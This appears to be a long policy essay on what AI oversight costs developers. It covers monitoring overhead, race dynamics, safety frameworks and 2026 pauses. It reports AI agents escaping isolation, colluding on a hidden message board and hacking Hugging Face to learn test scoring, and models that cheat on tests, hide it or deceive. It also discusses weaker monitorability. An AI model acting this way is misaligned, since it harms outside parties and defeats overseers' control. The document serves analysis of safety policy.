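If reasoning becomes less informative, the same 20% will also achieve less. Guan and colleagues found that monitors improved faster with extra computing power when given the model's chain of thought than when given only its actions and answers. A developer that saves money by giving up readable reasoning may therefore have to spend some of the savings on stronger monitors, and might still detect less.

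### From computing to months

Outsiders often want to know how far oversight would set a developer back in time. A rough conversion treats the overhead as computing that the developer has to wait for:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 + overhead) ÷ ln(annual growth)

If oversight adds 20% to the computing a developer needs, the delay in months is 12 × ln(1.2) ÷ ln(g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth factor of effective computing. Effective computing combines the amount of hardware with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. If it grows fourfold a year, the delay is 12 × 0.182 ÷ 1.386, or about 1.6 months. At tenfold growth, the delay is 0.95 months.

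A current estimate of growth is hard to find. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also found that each year, better algorithms roughly tripled what a given amount of computing could achieve. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 12 to 15 times a year, and a delay of a little under a month. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the delay would be about half that.

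These figures are upper limits in one respect, because they apply the 20% overhead to all of a company's computing. With an overhead of 8%, the delay at fourfold growth is about 20 days. The figures also assume that the company can't buy extra hardware to compensate and that monitoring brings it no benefit.

A developer that always spends 20% on monitoring stays 1.6 months behind where it would have been, rather than losing another 1.6 months each year. The lag would reach 2.9 months if the overhead rose to 40%. It could also grow over time if AI systems do much of the research, because less computing now would mean fewer discoveries later. If this lowered annual growth from 4 times to 3.8 times, for example, the developer would lose about another two weeks every year.

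Building the safeguards may well have taken OpenAI more time than running them. OpenAI reports that stricter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to move work to more isolated environments one workload at a time, and in mid-August a significant number were still waiting. The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, which alone is not far short of the 20 days in the calculation above. Much of this delay is one-off, and a developer that builds such controls before it needs them can probably avoid part of it.

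### Why estimates differ, and why some are negative

These estimates range from a net gain to a loss of a fifth of the computing, largely because researchers compare different things. Ouyang and colleagues compared a model before and after training, Guan and colleagues compared models of equal ability, and OpenAI got its 20% by comparing the computing needed to run an agent with and without monitors. Adding a percentage of accuracy to a percentage of computing requires deciding how much computing a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

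The choice of unsafe agent for comparison matters as much. Suppose an unsafe agent appears to complete 90% of its tasks but cheats on a sixth of those, while a safer agent completes 80% honestly. The safer agent scores ten points lower, but the unsafe agent really completed only 75%, so the safer one is five points better. Most of the reward that MONA gave up in the experiments described earlier was reward for this kind of cheating.

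Bakker and Anwar measured a similar gain. They started with a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. It cheated 86.3% of the time and wrote correct programs only 11.2% of the time. After the extra training, it cheated 26.6% of the time and got 48.6% of the programs right. A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, with only slightly more false alarms. They chose a badly behaved model on purpose, so ordinary models have less room to improve.

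Safety work tends to recover its cost when it fixes faults that also annoy customers. According to OpenAI, Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Customers want both improvements, so OpenAI would have good reason to make them even without a rule about oversight.

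Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than Sol. A company can make a model better behaved and more useful while its reasoning becomes less informative, and customers will barely notice the loss. A rule that puts oversight first matters most for this kind of work, because the market rewards developers for reliable products but hardly for readable reasoning.

Whether monitoring is worth its overhead depends on how much a failure would lose. In the earlier worked example, an agent had a 10% chance of serious misbehaviour, and people corrected half of the cases in time. Suppose running the agent takes computing worth 30 units, so a 20% overhead adds 6 units. To break even, monitoring has to raise the share of corrected cases by about 32 percentage points if an uncorrected failure would lose 200 units, but by only 3 points if it would lose 2,000.

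### Projects that nobody starts

A developer can lose far more by dropping a project than by monitoring it. In that example, with a possible loss of 200 units, the developer lost 36.45 units under a strict rule that forbade the agent, about six times the 6 units that monitoring would have taken.

That calculation is possible only because the example gives the agent's value. A real company can't benchmark a model that doesn't exist, and the people who know the project best are usually the ones who wanted to build it. Their estimate is also likely to be too high, for the reasons Smith and Winkler gave. Many projects never get an estimate, because staff who know the rule won't propose them.

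A developer that shelves a project will use the same computing power and staff for something else, as OpenAI did when it restricted its Astra models in August, so the loss is the difference in value between the two projects. If a developer shelves an agent worth 60 units and builds a system worth 45, ranking by ease of oversight reduces the benefit by 15 units.

A developer could start collecting evidence by recording each project it rejects, why, and what it expected the project to achieve. If a competitor later builds something similar, that product's sales and accidents would show roughly what the developer missed. The sample would be skewed, because competitors will mostly build what looks most profitable. It would also reveal little about research whose benefits go to the public, such as a medical system no company expects to make money from.

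## Whether one developer can afford the rule under competition

A careful developer that shelves a project can't stop a competitor from building it. The most common argument against adopting the rule alone is that the careful developer would fall behind, a less careful one would build the most powerful systems, and the world would end up less safe than if nobody had adopted the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI progress and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

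The argument has three premises:

1. Putting oversight first slows a developer enough to lose it the lead.
2. The rival that takes the lead is less careful.
3. Leading gives a developer influence over how safely others build AI.

### Why each developer might rush

In an invented example, two developers each choose whether to put oversight first or to rush. The table shows the units of benefit for developer A, then for developer B.

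| | B puts oversight first | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A puts oversight first | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
| A rushes | 60, 10 | 25, 25 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by rushing and 50 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 25 by rushing and 10 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 25 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful.

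Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as caught in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but think no company can slow down alone. In his essay, Pachocki says he focuses OpenAI's research on self-improving AI because he thinks a developer can't stay at the frontier without it. But he stresses that this doesn't make greatly accelerating AI research the right choice for researchers collectively.

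A penalty for rushing makes care the better choice against a careful rival if it exceeds 10 units, the difference between 60 and 50. Against a rival that rushes, the penalty has to exceed 15, the difference between 25 and 10. With a penalty between 10 and 15, each developer will do what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to be careful could be enough. An equal reward for reliable systems would have the same effect.

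Developers also compete over many releases, so they can respond to each other. Suppose each is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes forever. The developer that rushes first gains 10 units once and loses 25 in every later round. Being careful is the better choice if the developer values each round at least 29% as much as the one before. If the rival takes an extra round to notice the rushing, the threshold rises to 53%. Cooperation is therefore easier when developers can quickly see that a rival is rushing, but it fails if the first round decides everything.

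### A race with only one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race that ends after one round. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

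A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model also has a measure of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The team also risks an extra disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

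s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas. The figures illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
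|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities can also increase the danger. When all abilities are public, the leading team knows how close its nearest rival is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 can maintain complete safety.

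The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that a team can always go faster by cutting safety. It leaves out customers and regulators, and its basic version has no agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements could help. The AI market of 2026 is different because several companies sell strong models and can respond to one another's releases. The model would fit much better if one company automated its research and pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up. How much a developer should worry about such a race therefore depends on whether it expects self-improving AI to produce a permanent winner.

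### Whether oversight loses the lead

A 20% monitoring overhead would set a developer back by about 1.6 months if effective computing grows fourfold a year. That would erase a one-month lead but not a three-month one. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic is still at the frontier, which is some evidence that a company can withstand such losses, although outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up.

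Strict priority for oversight would put a developer at a far greater disadvantage than monitoring would, because it would rank automated AI research near the bottom of the list, however little the monitors cost. If Pachocki is right that a developer needs self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, a company that followed the strict rule would fall behind. OpenAI made a similar judgment around 2017, when it decided that it needed far more computing power to be at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. That decision succeeded, which gives Pachocki's view some support, but nobody has yet tested that view for self-improving AI. A developer that sells specialised systems, as Microsoft plans to, may also have less need to lead in general AI.

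But Pachocki also thinks AI progress will increasingly be limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring, in which case better oversight could make a developer faster. If monitoring delays one company by 1.6 months, and another has to stop for two months because its agents broke into outside systems and staff can't tell why, the company with better monitoring comes out slightly ahead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar real case, where OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The advantage disappears, though, if the less careful company has an accident and carries on anyway.

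Customers also give developers a reason to be careful, because a business that has lost files to an unreliable agent is unlikely to give the next one access to its payments. This works like the reward for reliability in the two-developer game. But customers can reward only the reliability they see, and they would hardly notice a loss of monitorability like Astra's.

### Whether the rival would do worse

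Even if an oversight rule makes the careful developer lose its lead, the rule can still reduce the total risk of catastrophe if the rival is careful enough. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of being first to build a dangerous system and would then have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule lowers that risk to 3%, but also lowers the developer's chance of being first to 40%. If its rival's risk is 15%, the total risk rises from 9% to 10.2%. If the rival's risk is 7%, the total falls from 5.8% to 5.4%.

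The rule does more harm than good if the rival's risk exceeds 9%. If the rule reduced the developer's chance of being first only to 57%, that threshold would rise to 43%. So the argument against acting alone is strong when the rule greatly reduces the developer's chance of being first and the rival is far more reckless, and weak otherwise.

Developers are poorly placed to judge how reckless their rivals are, so a company that refuses to slow down because it thinks its rival is more reckless could easily be wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* calls this a reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had also paused the general release of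 new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The most dangerous rival may also be a criminal group or a hostile government. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other people's AI. He wants to use the best available models to secure critical systems while there is still time, and expects to need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents and invent new protections. This is a serious argument against a long delay that only the careful developers observe.

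It doesn't support racing without oversight, which Pachocki himself considers absurd given the stakes. A defensive agent needs access to the systems it protects, so a company would want strong evidence that the agent was under control. Some defensive work is also easy to check. If an AI system finds a security flaw and proposes a repair, engineers can test whether the repair stops the attack. A developer could speed up that kind of work without relaxing its rules for automated research.

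### Whether influence requires the lead

Amodei's case for staying near the front relies on a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is possible and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few messages those companies become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best when the leading company does it, but concedes that it works to some extent for others and that leading speeds up the whole field.

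This is an executive's account of his own strategy, and it doesn't measure how much safer the industry became. The history of safety policies suggests that a company can have influence without having the strongest model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, METR, which sells no frontier model, first proposed responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published one in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

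The argument against adopting the rule alone holds only if a company loses most of its influence when it drops from first place to second. A developer needs some technical ability to be useful, since a company several years behind can't study the newest kinds of failure in its own models, but that is only a reason to stay close to the frontier.

### What developers' policies say about rivals

Frontier developers have written their worries about competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must stay more protective than that rival and share information to support its claim that it is. These conditions are meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on what the rival does. If OpenAI required monitors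 to catch 90% of misbehaviour and the rival caught only 60%, lowering OpenAI's requirement to 65% could still satisfy the condition that it stay more protective.

The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little harm. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds a new danger, whatever the rival has done. If two companies each have an independent 5% chance of such an escape, the chance of at least one is 9.75%. OpenAI's condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk should therefore rule out weaker safeguards against escapes, if the company estimates the risk correctly.

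OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, 2026, when it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause on rivals may change. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal obligations. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable.

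Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that voluntary commitments by AI companies are worthless.

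Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if necessary.
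- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this threshold may be near, although METR's measure differs from the one in the threshold.

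The argument about competition is mostly about a case the commitments don't cover, in which Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to. Its commitment to delay when it leads matches the race model, where a team with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions and still win. That commitment would be hard to trigger, though, because Anthropic would need clear evidence about all of its rivals' unreleased models, which companies keep secret.

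Google has expressed the same concern. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* stated that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since revised the framework, so that wording may no longer apply. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, more recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

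### Rules that would bind every developer

If developers won't slow down alone, they need a way to coordinate a slowdown. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei was among them, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures two days later. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they think those tools don't exist yet. The letter doesn't require any particular level of oversight or commit anyone to slowing down.

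Fortune (2026) describes the aim as tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, which the two-developer game lacks. Such checks would let a company notice sooner that its rival was rushing. Inspectors would need to be careful about what they published, because in the race model, knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. For example, they could confirm that a company's monitors work without revealing how close its next model is to completion.

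Rules for US companies alone would leave the same competitive pressure between countries. Fortune notes a long-standing belief that a pause would give China an advantage. It also reports that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls. In the race model, a larger US lead would leave more room for caution, but greater enmity would leave less, so the overall effect of combining the two policies is uncertain.

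The companies could also agree on limits themselves. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three recently passed state AI laws called on them to do so immediately, writing that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

An agreement between competitors carries a legal risk, however. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit doesn't ask for any level of oversight, and its main effect on safety may be to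 make companies' lawyers nervous about the conversations that a joint slowdown would require. A law that applied to each developer separately would largely avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. It gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to any level of oversight, but the minimum standards could if they set, for example, the share of planted misbehaviour that a company's monitors must catch.

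Three states have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

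None of these laws sets a general minimum for how well people must be able to check, monitor or correct an AI system. Developers have to publish a framework, but they largely decide how strict it is. In its framework for California, for instance, OpenAI uses its own risk tiers and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Publication still helps, because outsiders can compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards.

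The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the two-developer game, the penalty had to exceed 15 units to deter rushing, or 30% of what each developer earned when both were careful. Lawsuits and lost customers might make up some of the difference, but the fine alone wouldn't change a company's decision to rush.

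Stronger proposals are still at an early stage. Amodei's outline for legislation includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals on pacing soon and supports government action to change companies' incentives. Pachocki wants governments to turn companies' own policies into mandatory safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A mandatory bar would remove much of the advantage of rushing if the developers it covers can't set its level.

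## What developers did when oversight and benefit conflicted

Until the law sets such a bar, each developer decides for itself how much benefit to give up for oversight. Its past decisions are better evidence of this than its policies, especially if they delayed a model or ruled out a useful kind of training. Four things are worth knowing about each decision:

- what the developer gave up
- what reason it gave
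- whether the decision fits strict priority, a minimum bar, a weight, a tie-breaker or plain expected benefit
- whether the developer kept to it

### The computing power OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, an idea close to Pachocki's current plan.

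The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of a fixed amount, while OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly. If the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that total quadrupled every year, it would have 6,400 units in the fourth year. A team given 5 units a year would see its share fall from 5% to less than 0.1%.

The team seems to have received even less than this. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the team had never come close to its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. The company had also never settled how to calculate the share.

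The promise is closest to a weight. It reserved resources for research on control but didn't stop OpenAI from training any model.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. According to OpenAI, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named.

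METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Forlini writes that the agents had worked together for months before the break-in, and that OpenAI's staff hadn't known about the board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs is elementary.

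OpenAI says it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was large reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of frontier models. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. After three weeks of testing, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. A rule requiring a monitor for every agent with tools would not have depended on the company's own estimate of risk.

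Pachocki notes that the agents went far outside their task but didn't try to manipulate people. He gives this as an example of a weakness in training that rewards models for following written principles. Such training can work well on average but fail in situations it didn't cover, so an agent that respects one limit won't necessarily respect others.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

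### The August pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart.

On August 7 OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

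On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

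The main loss was time on the most advanced models, while work on products continued. Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also decided to cover the monitoring overhead itself instead of billing customers for it.

These decisions are consistent with the minimum requirements for Critical models in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The hold on the largest run seems to go further, because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment as well as better security.

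One part of the August response looks more like a ranking. When OpenAI moved paused jobs to its more secure systems, it put safety and alignment work first. But it chose these jobs for their purpose, not because they were easier to oversee.

OpenAI carried out the pauses but decided for itself when it had enough evidence to resume. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Forlini points out that outsiders could hardly tell whether the safeguards were adequate, because OpenAI hadn't yet published a full technical account of the incident. Axios reports that Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

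### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November account, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A month earlier, the company had described new controls to isolate risky work from the internet, but they were evidently incomplete.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped for 25 days, its models' time horizon would be about 15% shorter. The actual loss was probably smaller, because each pause covered only part of the company's work.

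During the second pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

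Shelving the model is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing training, because OpenAI had already paid for the training and was close to having something to sell. The loss depends on how soon a replacement arrives. If GPT-6.1 would have earned 10 units a month and an equally profitable model came out a month later, OpenAI lost 10 units. It would have lost much more if the replacement had taken a year.

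This was a minimum standard for alignment, not for ease of oversight. Customers don't want a deceptive model either, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone. A harder test would be whether a developer would shelve a profitable, well-behaved model because its reasoning was difficult to monitor.

Next, OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training after a series of incidents, as Campbell (2026) reported on October 23. This takes away realistic practice at using the live web, which many customers want agents to do. Developers can train agents on stored copies of web pages, but these don't respond as real sites do.

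OpenAI's November account describes safeguards at three stages. The company isolates its models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

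OpenAI has a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It covers every research job in which a model produces output, and OpenAI designed it to stop the output if the system itself goes down.

These safeguards improve containment and correctability more than monitorability. If OpenAI's monitors and staff take the full hour its process allows to raise and judge an alert, the 35-second stop is only about 1% of the delay. Except where a job stops automatically, OpenAI could save far more time by detecting and judging misbehaviour faster.

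### Automated AI research before mathematics

OpenAI, by contrast, put automated AI research ahead of mathematics. Pachocki attributes the decision to urgency, but ranking by ease of oversight would favour mathematics, at least where a program can check the proofs.

OpenAI gives up only the extra progress in mathematics that a special effort would bring. General training has already greatly improved models' mathematical ability.

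Pachocki's two reasons for the order, help with alignment and a place at the frontier, imply different uses for an automated researcher at OpenAI. Suppose the company does 10 units of safety research and 90 of capability research, and automation makes both five times faster. It then does 50 units of safety and 450 of capability research, so the gap grows from 80 units to 400. If the main purpose is alignment, OpenAI should give safety a much larger share of the automated work.

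The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would prefer the opposite order, with AI getting better at mathematics, or better still at medical research, and worse at improving itself, but thinks competition pushes developers the other way. An automated alignment researcher also needs many of the same abilities as a system that improves AI in general, so a company can hardly build one without coming close to building the other. Mowshowitz is encouraged by one point in Pachocki's account, that developers can to some extent choose which abilities to advance.

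Pachocki wants to strengthen alignment and monitoring while developers coordinate a slowdown, and he says OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if models then improve more slowly.

Mowshowitz praises Pachocki's candour but says OpenAI still has to act on it and make firmer commitments. On this reading, OpenAI and the other leading developers still plan by default to move quickly towards self-improving AI. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will act, but they delayed some of its work without lowering the priority of automated research. OpenAI is in effect ranking its goals by expected benefit, and it counts the hoped-for help on alignment as a large part of that benefit.

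### The design of GPT-6 Astra

A second choice that favoured benefit over oversight was a model's design. According to reports from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", the looped design described earlier, which moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text.

OpenAI replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 could take, say, 100 consecutive steps of reasoning per token, Astra could take at most 200. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can take many thousands of consecutive steps, so a long enough chain of reasoning would still have to pass through the text.

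The reply therefore rules out the most worrying possibility, that Astra could reason indefinitely without writing anything down. But measured monitorability still fell, and Astra's depth, at most twice GPT-4's, may explain only part of its improvement on AISI's mathematics tests. Better pretraining probably contributed too, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily separate the two causes.

Mowshowitz thinks the leak briefly made the situation look worse than it was. Mowshowitz also thinks Pachocki hurried to correct it because rivals might have given up readable reasoning too if they believed OpenAI had gained a large advantage by doing so. Mowshowitz still finds Astra's low monitorability alarming, and notes that Pachocki's essay doesn't discuss changes in architecture as a possible cause, but credits OpenAI with being unusually open about the problem.

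Astra's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, sets a limit on further loss of monitorability. This is the closest OpenAI has come to setting a minimum level of monitorability. The limit applies only to later models, because OpenAI had already accepted the loss in Astra.

A limit like this works best when measured from a fixed starting point. If each model could be 10% less monitorable than the one before, monitorability would fall to 59% of its original level after five generations, even though no single step looked large. The limit also has to hold for very profitable models, or developers will in practice be weighing oversight against profit.

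Pachocki hopes to recover some of what monitors have lost, partly by training them on models' internal activity as well as their written reasoning. If that works, a design with less readable reasoning might be acceptable, but OpenAI adopted Astra's design before anyone had shown that the approach works.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has come closest to stating strict priority as a policy. In November 2025 it formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) commits the company to putting people first and to faster innovation, and adds, "The order is key." He means that developers should avoid harm first and accelerate afterwards. He wants Microsoft's systems to be mostly specialised and to have limited autonomy, which he expects will make them easier to contain and align.

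Suleyman's main examples differ greatly in how easily people could oversee them. Microsoft's medical system correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Those cases have known answers, so researchers can score the system immediately, but doctors who use it on new patients won't have known answers to check it against. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that supports them and sometimes disagrees with them for their own good. Nobody has a reliable test of whether a companion does this well, so it would probably rank close to the persuasive chatbot in the earlier comparison.

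Suleyman discussed the drawback in three interviews published on the same day as the essay. Albergotti reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Semafor, 2025) that Suleyman thought developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff". People also need to be able to control models in language they understand, rather than in the columns of numbers that models use internally.

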